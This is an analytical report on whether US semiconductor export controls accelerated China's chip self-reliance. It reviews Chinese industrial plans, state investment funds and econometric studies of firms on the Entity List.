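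China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs along the whole chain of key technologies, with integrated circuits first on the list, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. It also plans to develop high-performance AI chips and the software to run them. The plan's opening chapter describes rivalry between major countries as more intense than ever. Yet its priorities go far beyond what the United States restricts. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) lists agriculture, energy and gas turbines among the fields marked for self-reliance, and traces the plan's emphasis on indigenous innovation back to 2006.

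| Date | Document | Promise on chips or AI | Nearest earlier US measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Science programme | Two chip megaprojects; foreign technology at 30% or less by 2020 | None close in time |
| June 2014 | Chip guidelines | Leading group, national fund, goals to 2030 | None on chips; Snowden disclosures in 2013 |
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025 | Chinese substitutes for imports in key industries by 2025 | Listing of four supercomputing organisations, February 2015 |
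| Mid-2020 | Document No. 8 | Tax and duty exemptions for chip companies | Wider foreign direct product rule, May 2020 |
| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | Breakthroughs in high-end chips and processors | SMIC's listing, December 2020 |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Unconventional measures" for chips; high-performance AI chips | Easier licensing of H200-class chips, January 2026 |

It is hard to see any effect of the October 2022 controls in this sequence. According to CSIS, Beijing reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) in new chip subsidies after the controls, but by January 2023 the plan was said to be on hold. A senior US official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China had been "already an eleven" before October 2022. If so, the controls could not have increased China's effort much. But a US official had a motive to believe this, because it would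 mean that the controls had not made China more determined. State spending also still had room to rise, and it did rise after the controls.

### The Big Fund

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, buys shares in foundries, memory makers, toolmakers and chip designers rather than giving them grants. It can later sell the shares and reinvest the money. Its capital comes from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry*. Its backing also helps companies get bank loans and local government money. The capital it raises is therefore a poor measure of annual subsidy, but it gives some idea of how much the central government was willing to commit.

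The State Council first planned a fund of 120 billion yuan, according to Digitimes, and the first phase ended up with about 139 billion.

| Phase | Launch | Capital (billion yuan) | Increase on previous phase | Increase per year | Share of that year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2014 | 139 | | | 0.22% |
| 2 | October 2019 | 204 | 47% | 8% | 0.21% |
| 3 | May 2024 | 344 | 69% | 12% | 0.25% |

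(In dollars, CSIS puts the first phase at $21 billion and the second at $35 billion. The second figure looks too high, since 204 billion yuan was worth about $29 billion in 2019.)

The second phase seems to have been planned before the Huawei listing, although it came five months after it. In early March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban, the press was already reporting that the fund was trying to raise up to 200 billion yuan, almost exactly what it got. The first phase was also due to finish investing after five years, so a successor in 2019 was on schedule. Relative to the economy, the second phase was no bigger than the first.

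The fund's growth quickened before the third phase, as the threat-based theory predicts. If the fund had kept growing by 8% a year, it would have raised about 290 billion yuan in May 2024. It raised about 54 billion yuan more ($7 billion to $8 billion), to be invested over several years. This is a rough estimate of the extra effort made through the fund, and the AI boom contributed to it along with the October 2022 controls. Three phases give only two growth rates to compare, so one unusually large or small phase could look like a break in the trend.

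Much of the state's financial support for chips comes from outside the Big Fund. CSIS counts 15 local government chip funds worth another $25 billion, and cites an American industry estimate from 2021 that direct and indirect subsidies exceeded $50 billion. In January 2025 the central government also set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, but part of the money came from the Big Fund's third phase, so adding the two totals would count some of it twice. Press reports in December 2025 described a further package of 200 billion to 500 billion yuan under discussion. The 2023 precedent is a reason not to count such packages before the money arrives.

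Some of the money was lost or stolen. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate, went bankrupt after taking tens of billions of yuan from state funds and the China Development Bank. In 2022, as Borst recounts, Chinese authorities arrested the heads of Unigroup and the Big Fund and investigated them for corruption. A court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence in 2025. HSMC, a planned chip foundry in Wuhan, announced an investment of more than 100 billion yuan and collapsed before reaching production. These cases fit the view that domestic politics drives much of the spending. But Unigroup and the Big Fund also built up Yangtze Memory, now China's leading maker of flash memory, and a fund that backs many risky companies will have some failures even if its managers are honest.

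### Orders to buy Chinese

The state can also help chipmakers by guaranteeing them customers, an idea that again predates the chip controls. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a July 2013 article in a finance ministry newspaper on government purchasing, which gave the Snowden disclosures as a reason to back domestic network and software companies. In September 2022, a month before the October controls, the government told state-owned companies in a confidential directive, Document 79, to replace foreign software by 2027.

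The orders on chips came later and were stricter. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025) describes a 50% domestic sourcing rule that was first tried in Shanghai and then extended nationwide. In November 2025 Beijing began to require state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign components, and officials decided case by case on those further along. By the end of 2025, officials were reportedly telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment in new production lines had to be Chinese.

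These orders are better evidence of state effort than speeches, because they make companies give something up. Many Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, probably because their engineers are used to its CUDA software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. If market demand alone explained Huawei's growth, Beijing would not have to forbid Nvidia's chips.

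But a government can protect an industry without fearing containment. Borst notes that in 2016 China left the batteries of Samsung and LG, then leading makers, off the list that qualified for electric-vehicle subsidies. China did this even though nobody was denying it batteries. The chip orders look much like the battery policy, and it is hard to know how far Beijing would have gone with them if foreign chips had always been freely available.

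### A study of Chinese newspapers

Tan and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, tried to date the change in Chinese thinking more exactly. They collected articles with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title, published in over 650 official newspapers between January 2005 and December 2021. They report a total of over half a million articles in their abstract but 482,220 in their description of the method. To keep the pandemic from affecting the results, they excluded any article that mentioned COVID-19 or vaccines.

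They then measured how common two groups of terms were each month, one on technology security, including "network security" and "data sovereignty", and one on decoupling, including "chokepoint" and "self-reliance". They read these newspapers as a record of what leaders wanted officials to think, because the party-state controls them. Some circulate mainly among party members or soldiers.

Use of security terms rose sharply after the Snowden disclosures began in June 2013 and stayed above its earlier level. Use of decoupling terms first jumped in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban, and spiked again when Huawei was added to the Entity List in May 2019. Mentions of "international cooperation" levelled off and then declined. Before 2018, only security-focused newspapers wrote much about decoupling, but general, economic and technical newspapers later took it up too. High-level laws and party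 documents followed a similar pattern.

Tan and colleagues explain this with what they call knowledge shocks, unexpected events that reveal something about the risks or benefits of depending on foreign technology. China's military and main planning agency had long worried about security, while the commerce and foreign ministries saw more to gain from openness. A shock gave leaders a focal point for bringing these agencies into line. On this account, structure cannot explain the timing, because the balance of power between China and the United States did not shift suddenly in April 2018.

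The paper also considers whether Xi was the real cause. He took over the party in November 2012, but newspaper coverage did not change at once, and in March 2013 he was still urging more exchange with foreign scientists. His speeches turned to network security that August, after the Snowden leaks. The timing is fairly persuasive evidence that the first shock, rather than Xi, caused the change, though a new leader might also need nine months to impose his views.

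The study has other weaknesses. A research assistant chose the terms by reading the *People's Daily*. A word like "chokepoint" can spread as a slogan even if effort does not rise with it. The first American tariffs also came in 2018, so the ZTE ban was not the only shock that year. Most importantly here, the articles stop ten months before the October 2022 chip controls.

### Whether a realist can accept the finding

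Tan and colleagues present their result as a problem for realism. They say realists expect states to keep innovation at home, but China spent about three decades joining international research and production networks.

Walt's theory can easily explain the shocks themselves. In his theory, a threat depends partly on offensive capability and perceived intentions, and China learned about both from the Snowden disclosures and the ZTE ban. Chinese officials learned from the ban that Washington could cripple a large company within weeks and was willing to do so. In this case, "knowledge shock" may be just another name for a sudden rise in perceived threat.

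The power-based theory is harder to defend. A follower of Waltz can answer that China used openness to get stronger, by learning from foreign companies until it could replace them. The 2006 target for foreign technology supports this reading, in which the goal stayed roughly the same while the shocks changed the method and the urgency. This reply is reasonable, but it accepts Tan and colleagues' account of the timing. It also counts both opening up and closing off as self-help, so neither can test the theory, which risks becoming compatible with anything China does.

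Tan and colleagues find that after 2018 Chinese leaders set out to remove "chokepoints" in chips, and also in seeds, farm machinery and deep-sea exploration, where the ZTE ban had interrupted nothing. A government that only wanted to repair the damage would have concentrated on chips and related components. The broader response suggests that Chinese leaders drew a general conclusion about American intentions, which is closer to Walt's theory than to the idea that China was simply learning from a lost supply.

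### Thanks from Huawei and warnings from Nvidia

In 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that the company would not have developed its new LogicFolding chip design if the United States had not forced it to. According to Tom's Hardware, he also thanked the United States for enabling China's chip industry "to truly grow". In October the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave the *New York Times* a message for Donald Trump: "Pass on our thanks to him". *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports this remark alongside an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia will produce more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026.

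Such remarks from Huawei's leaders, which critics of the controls like to quote, are weak evidence that the controls helped China's chip industry. Huawei would gain if Washington decided that the controls were pointless and lifted them. The remarks also please a government that subsidises the company, and reassure customers who wonder whether its chips will keep improving. Suppose Huawei's leaders would say this with 90% probability if the controls had helped the industry, and with 80% probability if the controls had hurt it. Hearing it should then raise someone's estimate of the chance that the controls helped from 50% to only about 53%.

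Nvidia's interests are just as plain. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that cutting Chinese companies off from American chips would push them to build their own. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion after one of the bans, so he had good reason to oppose them whether or not he was right. He also claims that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 95% to zero, but OKDIARIO's *Washington tried to slow China's chips* (2026) cites market data, seen by Reuters, showing that Nvidia had 55% of accelerator shipments to China in 2025. Both figures could be right if he meant a later month, but it would be badly misleading to cite zero as the result of several years of controls.

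Unlike Xu, Chinese analysts in the writings that Duchâtel and colleagues survey often maintain that China would hold its course even if Washington relaxed the controls. If they are right, the controls did not cause that course, and the United States deserves less credit for it than Xu gives. But telling Americans that concessions would change nothing may also be a bargaining position.

### What self-reliance costs

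China spent nearly $250 billion on industrial policy of all kinds in 2019, almost three times as much as the United States, according to an estimate that Borst cites. Subsidies to the chip industry reached 10% of companies' revenue in 2023, more than double the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Government debt, broadly measured, nearly doubled between 2019 and 2024. Borst also points to foreign backlash, which is harder to quantify. Trading partners have responded to Chinese industrial policy with tariffs and restrictions, which make the outside world look even less reliable to Beijing.

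Duchâtel and colleagues report a more relaxed view among Chinese analysts, who regard duplicate factories in rival cities as a deliberate and temporary inefficiency. In this view, local governments back competing companies, the weak ones fail, and the survivors are strong enough to compete globally. The analysts see electric vehicles as a model. But chips were the only one of the ten Made in China 2025 sectors to miss its targets, so the method has not yet been shown to work for them.

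The US controls account for only part of these costs. The 2019 estimate covers every industry, and most of that spending would have happened anyway. Budgets also omit the cost to data centre operators, who get less computing power for their money and pay more for electricity when Beijing makes them install weaker Chinese chips. Some American supporters of the controls would count this waste as a success, since money spent on recreating foreign machines is not available for anything else.

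### What dates can settle

Chinese newspapers began to focus on decoupling in April 2018, but the Big Fund's second phase was no larger relative to GDP than its first, and growth picked up only in the third. The fund's accounts therefore suggest that the ZTE ban changed Chinese policy less than the newspaper coverage implies, though the accounts leave out tax breaks and procurement orders.

The response to the October 2022 controls is even harder to date because some of it came before them. After the ZTE ban, Chinese leaders expected more bans, and companies bought far more chips and machines than they needed at the time. A simple before-and-after comparison would treat this early response as part of the trend and understate the effect of American pressure. The ChatGPT boom biases the comparison the other way, toward overstating that effect.

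Timing alone cannot separate the effects of the controls, the AI boom and the five-year planning cycle, because all three affected China as a whole. Comparing companies could help, because Washington listed some Chinese firms but not other, similar ones. If the listed firms then raised their research spending by more than the others did, neither the AI boom nor a national plan would easily explain the difference.

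## Statistical studies of firms hit by US controls

Washington has restricted exports of some goods to China but not similar goods, and it has put some Chinese companies on the Entity List but not their rivals. Economists use these differences in treatment to estimate how the controls affected research, patents and sales. They mostly find that firms on the list came under real strain, but disagree about whether those firms then invented more or less.

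### Difference-in-differences

Nearly all of these economists use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose a listed firm files 100 patents in the year before its listing and 130 in the year after, while a similar unlisted firm goes from 100 to 120. The estimated effect of listing is the listed firm's increase of 30 minus the unlisted firm's increase of 20, or 10 patents. Subtracting the unlisted firm's increase removes the effect of anything that influenced both firms equally, such as the AI boom or a new five-year plan.

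The estimate is right only if the listed firm would also have grown by 20 without the listing. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. They cannot test it for the years after the listing, so they check whether the two groups grew at similar rates in earlier years. The assumption is risky here because US officials choose firms that worry them, and those tend to be bigger and more inventive than the rest. Some researchers therefore match each listed firm with an unlisted one that had a similar record before the listing.

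The comparison firm must also be unaffected by the policy. Suppose the unlisted firm filed 15 of its 120 patents because it feared being listed next. Without that fear it would have filed 105, so the true effect on the listed firm is 25 patents, not 10. American pressure produced 40 extra patents across the two firms, but the estimate includes only 10 of them.

### The 2007 rule on military goods

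The cleanest comparison uses a rule from June 2007, fifteen years before the October 2022 controls. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, began to require a licence for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were intended for military use in China. Its draft of July 2006 had covered 77 product categories. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 and controlled the other 59, many of them electrical machinery and parts, the group that includes semiconductors. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products BIS had dropped.

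The dropped products are a good comparison because BIS had originally wanted to control them too. But BIS considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so its choice of which products to drop was not random.

Firms that had relied on the controlled goods cut their imports of them from the United States by 89.5%, relative to the average before the rule. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers filled only part of the gap. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications related to the controlled technologies rose by 65.1% and all others by 41.6%. The increase in total applications is smaller than both of these because the percentages are rough and come from separate estimates on a transformed scale. Sales fell by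 3.4%.

Some of these results depend on the statistical method. When Liu and colleagues matched the firms one to one, the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The rise in total patents was not significant under another method, which needs complete records and so left far fewer firms. The rise in patents on controlled technologies remained significant under both methods.

Their most striking figure is a 361% rise in related patents among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods. The base was low, and the average supplier went from filing about 0.02 such patents a year before the rule to about 0.09 afterwards. Across the 1,321 suppliers in the sample, this is a real but modest increase of some 90 applications a year.

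Even this figure may overstate innovation among suppliers, because the researchers identified suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014 and assumed that the same firms had been suppliers all along. A company that invented a substitute in 2009 and won customers with it would therefore count as an existing supplier that had responded to the rule.

Still, this is good evidence that cutting off an input can push Chinese firms to do more research. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the chip controls, because firms hit by the 2007 rule could still buy much of what they needed abroad, whereas no country sells China extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

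### How much listed firms shrink

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* is a study of the Entity List by three economists at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its total assets by 36% and its workforce by 33%. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% after five years, though the last figure is based only on firms listed before 2020. Profits and the ratios that might predict bankruptcy did not change significantly.

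The large fall in revenue is odd, because the Entity List restricts what a firm can buy, not what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that listed firms made worse products without American parts, could not fill their orders, or scared off customers, but they cannot tell which mattered most. Listed firms kept more workers for each yuan of sales than before and sold little of their physical plant, which suggests that many hoped to recover.

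The sample covers only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. Each firm needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, and the data end in 2024, so the sample excludes the hundreds of organisations listed in 2023 and 2024. It also excludes any firm that collapsed quickly, which makes the damage look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the researchers could not see whether owners moved business to new, unlisted companies. If they did, some of the lost revenue was still being earned in China under another name.

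Hayakawa and Yang (2025) found much less damage in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. They studied listed manufacturers and information technology companies from 2015 to 2022, and matched each affected company with one that had similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies. Total assets fell by about 6%, but this result disappeared under a second method. Revenue did not change significantly.

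The two results are far apart, but the samples are also very different. Albertson and colleagues include private companies, and the firms in their sample that were on the US list had about 640 employees on average. Publicly traded companies are often larger and can raise money more easily. Hayakawa and Yang also count a company as affected if another company in its group was on the list, although listing does not automatically extend to sister companies, and they measure effects only up to one year after listing. All of this would tend to make their estimate smaller. Listing probably shrinks firms, but the 58% figure can't safely be applied to a large, well-connected Chinese technology company.

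### More patents or fewer

In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) find that listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when patents are weighted by later citations. They studied about 28,000 Chinese firms that patent regularly, whether publicly traded or not, and matched listed firms with others in the same sector that had similar patent records. In a revised version, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that the matched groups had filed similar numbers of most kinds of patent before the listings.

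Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, reach the opposite conclusion. They report that listing raised patent applications by about 66% at 30 publicly traded companies between 2017 and 2022, but their coefficient of 0.664 is on a logarithmic scale and implies a rise of about 94%. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft they call very preliminary, also find that patents increased at listed firms, and that R&D spending rose by 195 million to 248 million yuan, compared with an average of 684 million. Hayakawa and Yang find no significant change in R&D spending.

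| Study | Listed firms | Period | Comparison firms | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149, traded and private | 2012–2024 | Unlisted firms in the same industries, weighted to resemble the listed ones | Revenue −58%, workforce −33%, assets −36% |
| Cao and colleagues | Up to 182, traded and private | 2006–2021 | Matched on sector and patent record | Patents −9.9%; weighted by quality, −14.0% |
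| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded, including sister companies | 2015–2022 | One matched company each | R&D spending unchanged, subsidies +23% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30, publicly traded | 2017–2022 | Other publicly traded companies, unmatched | Patents +66% as reported |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | 46, publicly traded | Listings up to 2023 | Other publicly traded companies | Patents and R&D spending up |

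A rise in low-quality patents from listed firms cannot explain the disagreement, though Chinese companies have often filed such patents when officials rewarded them for the number of filings. Cao and colleagues find a fall even before they adjust for quality, and Liu, Ruan and Zheng find a rise in invention patents, which in China have to meet a higher standard than other kinds.

The quality adjustment relies on patents filed in the United States, in Europe or through the international system, because Chinese citation records are less complete. A listed firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to pay for foreign patents, so its quality-weighted total could fall even if its engineers were as inventive as before.

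The choice of comparison firms probably matters more. Before they were listed, the companies in Zhang and colleagues' sample filed roughly three times as many patents as the typical unlisted company. The researchers adjust for each company's usual level of patenting, but not for the chance that these companies would have grown faster anyway. They find no significant difference in trend before the listings, but their data start in 2017, so they have only one earlier year to check for a company listed in 2018.

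Liu, Ruan and Zheng's patent equations are weaker still. As written, they adjust for industry and year but not for each company's usual level of patenting. Firms on the list filed an average of 32 patents a year in their data, and other firms 16. Part of the effect they attribute to the list may therefore reflect higher patenting that had already led Washington to choose those firms.

Researchers often measure effort by R&D intensity, which is R&D spending divided by assets or revenue. This can also confuse the results, because the ratio rises when a firm shrinks and its R&D budget stays the same. If the firm's assets fall by 6%, for example, its R&D intensity rises by about 6%. With the 58% loss of revenue that Albertson and colleagues estimate, an unchanged R&D budget would more than double as a share of revenue. Hayakawa and Yang think earlier researchers who found rising R&D intensity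 may have been measuring shrinking firms. The same objection applies to the R&D results of Zhang and colleagues, who divide spending by operating income.

One explanation is that listing affects firms differently. In the World Bank paper, the whole decline comes from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Firms without such partners filed more patents after listing, mainly because more of them filed at least one in a given year. Firms that already had large patent portfolios also lost less than others. A sample with many firms that had American research partners would therefore tend to show a decline, while one made up mostly of other firms might show a rise.

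Subsidies complicate all of these estimates. Hayakawa and Yang find that government subsidies to affected companies rose by about 23% in the year of listing. When a firm loses its American suppliers and gains a subsidy at the same time, researchers can observe only the combined effect. An estimate of whether US controls led to more Chinese research should include the subsidy's effect, since the listing seems to have triggered the subsidy. But the subsidy makes it harder to tell whether firms innovate in response to being cut off by foreigners.

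The listings also affected the unlisted comparison firms. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, find that American suppliers of a newly listed firm became more likely to drop other Chinese customers too, probably because they feared that those customers would pass goods on. Cao and colleagues find that unlisted Chinese firms patented somewhat less after the United States listed a leading firm in their technology field. If so, their comparison group was also declining, and the damage from listing was greater than 9.9%. But Liu, Ruan and Zheng find that unlisted firms importing the same American goods as listed ones patented more, which would mean the damage was smaller.

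The World Bank estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from comparing listed firms with others that had similar patent records. It suggests that listing modestly reduced the number of inventions at the typical listed firm, at least among those listed by 2019. Hayakawa and Yang's finding that R&D spending did not change is compatible with this, since a firm without its American partners could get fewer patents from the same budget. The claim that listing greatly increased innovation at the listed firms themselves rests on weaker comparisons.

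### Suppliers and rivals

Under national substitution, a listed firm could shrink while the Chinese companies around it grew. Huawei, for instance, might sell fewer phones while a Chinese maker of chip equipment took orders that used to go to suppliers in California. A researcher who looked only at the listed firm would see just the loss.

Investors seem to expect such a shift. Liu, Ruan and Zheng measured how share prices moved relative to the market in the days around each listing. Shares in Chinese suppliers of the newly listed firm gained about 3.5%, and shares in American suppliers lost about 2.7%. A share price is only a forecast, but investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have less reason to exaggerate than officials or company chairmen do.

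It is less clear whether those Chinese suppliers also became more inventive. In the abstract of their January 2025 draft, Liu, Ruan and Zheng write that suppliers significantly increased their R&D and patents, but their detailed results show that patenting fell at the direct suppliers of listed firms and rose at other companies in the suppliers' industries. In a conference poster from later in 2025, they report that innovation improved at the suppliers too, led by state-owned ones. They had identified only 126 supplier companies, from records of each firm's five largest suppliers and customers. The finding on direct suppliers is weak evidence until they explain why it changed direction between the draft and the poster.

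Cao and colleagues have firmer evidence of a similar pattern across technology fields, using patent citations to trace which fields draw on which. Optics, for example, is upstream of a sanctioned field if inventors in that field often cite optics patents, and robotics is downstream if its inventors often cite patents in the sanctioned field. Chinese firms in upstream fields patented slightly more after the sanctions, and firms in downstream fields patented less. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei found much the same in an earlier study of patent citations.

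This fits a simple account of substitution, in which sanctions create demand for whatever the sanctioned field needs and hold back the fields that depend on its results. For chips, that would mean more Chinese work on materials and machines but less on products that require the best processors. However, a citation shows that one inventor drew on another's idea, or at least had to acknowledge it, not that one company bought anything from another. The upstream gain was also modest.

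Non-Chinese companies also replaced some of the lost American supply. Crosignani and colleagues find that listed firms formed new ties with Chinese suppliers after losing American ones, but that their existing non-American suppliers also earned more revenue and profit. They cite ASML, which sold China more lithography machines until the Dutch government stepped in. Switching from American to Dutch suppliers reduces China's losses but does not make it more self-reliant.

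The controls also cost American suppliers money. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that US suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% when Washington put their customers under export controls, a loss of $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in total. These suppliers also lost revenue, profits, bank lending and staff, and within three years they had not found new customers at home or in friendly countries. Liu, Ruan and Zheng find that such suppliers' patents also became less valuable.

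CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of the New York study's authors, accepts that the controls impose these costs but says that they are the wrong measure. It argues that what matters is the competitive position of American firms relative to foreign ones, and that the greater danger is that other countries' companies will sell China what American companies are barred from selling. Waltz would agree that relative position matters most. But American suppliers pay for much of the research that keeps the United States ahead, so their losses could affect that position too. Neither side has measured relative position.

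### State balancing or market demand

If the threat-based theory is right, the Chinese state should give firms more support when the United States pressures them. The 23% rise in subsidies is the best firm-level evidence that it does.

Subsidies rose significantly at companies for which US licence applications face a presumption of denial, but not at those for which US officials decide applications case by case. The second group built up inventories instead. Beijing apparently gave the most help where the American restriction was most severe.

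The payments may have had a less strategic motive. Local officials often rescue large employers in trouble, and might have paid just as much if a fire or a lost lawsuit had caused the damage. The increase also appeared to last only one year in Hayakawa and Yang's data. That looks more like emergency relief than a sustained build-up, although a slower programme would not show up in a short data series.

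The response to the 2007 rule looks less like state balancing. Private firms did most of the extra research, though the sample contained too few state-owned firms to rule out a response among them. Managers who had lost access to an imported component had commercial reasons to replace it or redesign their products, regardless of their government's view of American power.

After 2018 the state may have played a larger part. Liu, Ruan and Zheng report on their poster that state-owned companies led the gains among both the suppliers and the competitors of listed firms. If that holds up, Beijing may have begun to direct the kind of substitution it had earlier left to the market. For now, this inference depends on the same unstable supplier results, and on a different method from the one used for 2007.

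### From firms to national capacity

A difference-in-differences estimate can be badly misleading as a measure of national capacity. Suppose a listed firm's sales fall from 100 to 70 and an unlisted Chinese rival takes all the lost business, raising its own sales from 100 to 130. With the rival as the comparison, the estimated effect of listing is −60, even though China's total sales have not changed.

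The method is also of little use for studying the most important controls. The October 2022 rules applied to the whole of China, so every Chinese firm that wanted an advanced accelerator faced the same restriction. Firms that did not want one are a poor comparison. Most of the patent data also end before those rules could have had much effect. The studies mainly test narrower measures, and a firm that could still get a chip through an unlisted affiliate in 2019 might not have been able to in 2023.

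Averages can also mislead, because a few companies account for most of China's advanced chips. A study that counts each firm once gives a drone maker with 600 employees the same weight as SMIC. The largest companies are also the hardest to match with comparable firms, and no Chinese company off the US Entity List resembles Huawei. Huawei's shares do not trade on an exchange, so it is missing from samples of publicly traded companies.

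Hayakawa and Yang's figures for Huawei show why the missing comparison matters. The company spent 59.6 billion yuan on R&D in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. Spending was far higher after the 2019 listing than before it, but its growth slowed from about 19% a year in the three years to 2018 to about 12% a year in the next four. Critics of the controls could cite the higher spending as proof that pressure made Huawei try harder. The listing may instead have slowed Huawei's research, or it may have led Huawei to protect a budget that a company with collapsing phone sales would otherwise have cut.

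Patents are a poor guide to the frontier. A company can patent a new light source for lithography years before it has a working machine, and most of a foundry's tacit know-how never appears in a patent. Chipmaking also involves many steps, and the weakest one limits output. Hundreds of Chinese suppliers could improve their etching tools, chemicals and inspection equipment, increasing the number of inventive firms and patents every year, but a single missing machine could still prevent China from producing leading chips in quantity.

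## Chipmaking: segments under strict and loose controls compared

The Dutch government has kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China since 2019, while Chinese factories that make older chips can still buy most of the foreign equipment they want. If controls speed up Chinese progress, Chinese companies should have gained most in the segments with the strictest controls.

### The Bernstein comparison

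In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024), Gregory Allen of CSIS concludes that the complexity of a segment's technology and market predicts Chinese progress better than the controls do, and that China made the most progress where there were no controls. He draws on an analysis by Bernstein Research, a firm that advises investors, which compared China's progress with the self-sufficiency targets in the 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025. Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips, but thought it might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials.

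Older kinds of chips fit his argument well. The United States restricts them only lightly, and Chinese capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, reaching about half of the world total. This figure comes from *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a 2026 CSIS article in which Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell disagree with Allen about the effect of the controls.

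But Bernstein's forecasts now look doubtful. According to Shivakumar and colleagues, Chinese-made chips met only about 30% of home demand in 2025, against an official target of 70%, while Chinese toolmakers took 35% of their home market, against a target of 30%. On these figures, China did better in equipment, where Bernstein expected it to do worse. The comparison with the equipment target may be wrong, though. In Allen's list of the roadmap's targets, the 30% applies only to equipment for 14-to-20-nanometre chips, and Chinese toolmakers sell mostly to factories making older ones.

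Allen's best examples of progress without controls, solar cells and electric vehicles, come from outside the chip industry. The United States never restricted equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. The Chinese company Naura makes tools for both solar cells and chips, but it is much further behind foreign rivals in chips. Allen attributes the difference to chipmaking tools being more complex.

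This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens his comparison. Washington restricts what China finds hard to make, because restricting anything else would achieve little. Suppose that without controls, Chinese companies would gain 20 percentage points of the home market in an easy segment over five years and 4 points in a hard one. If Washington restricts the hard segment and the gain there rises to 10 points, Chinese companies still gain twice as much in the easy segment, even though the controls more than doubled their gain in the hard one.

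The comparison refutes the idea that Chinese industries need American pressure to succeed, but it can't show how the controls affected the segments they covered. A better test is whether progress in those segments sped up or slowed down. Allen gathered the R&D spending of the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers and found very rapid growth from 2015, with somewhat slower growth after 2021. That counts against the idea that the controls started the boom. It is weaker evidence that they didn't speed it up, since percentage growth tends to slow as companies get bigger. The data also omit Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish accounts, and end before the sharpest reported rise in the toolmakers' market share.

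### Why foundries switched to Chinese tools

In *Innovation under Pressure*, Paul Triolo (2026) makes the most detailed case that the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking. His argument is about customers and relies mainly on unnamed industry insiders, so outsiders cannot check much of his evidence.

Before the controls, Chinese foundries had good reasons to avoid Chinese tools. A wafer passes through hundreds of steps, and a bad machine at any one of them can ruin it. A manager who could buy an etching machine from Lam Research or Applied Materials would have saved little by taking a risk on a Chinese one. Chinese toolmakers therefore sold few machines to leading factories and learned little about how their machines performed in mass production. As a result, their tools stayed worse and foundries kept avoiding them.

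The controls made the foreign tool risky too. The US government might stop the supplier from delivering new machines or repairing installed ones. A manager now had to weigh a better foreign tool that might become useless against a worse Chinese one whose maker would still be able to service it in five years. Factories above certain technical thresholds could not get new American tools at all.

Once a foundry starts buying Chinese tools, it has an interest in making them work. Its engineers run test wafers, trace the defects and tell the toolmaker what to fix. The sales fund the next version, which other foundries can buy with less risk. Triolo says this is how Naura and AMEC, which specialises in etching, have gone from copying foreign tools to improving their own designs. One insider called the change the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

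Yangtze Memory (YMTC) is the best-documented case. In 2019 the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production, according to Nikkei Asia reporting that Allen cites. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, so the effort fits the threat-based theory. The company acted because it feared controls, probably after seeing what happened to ZTE and Huawei.

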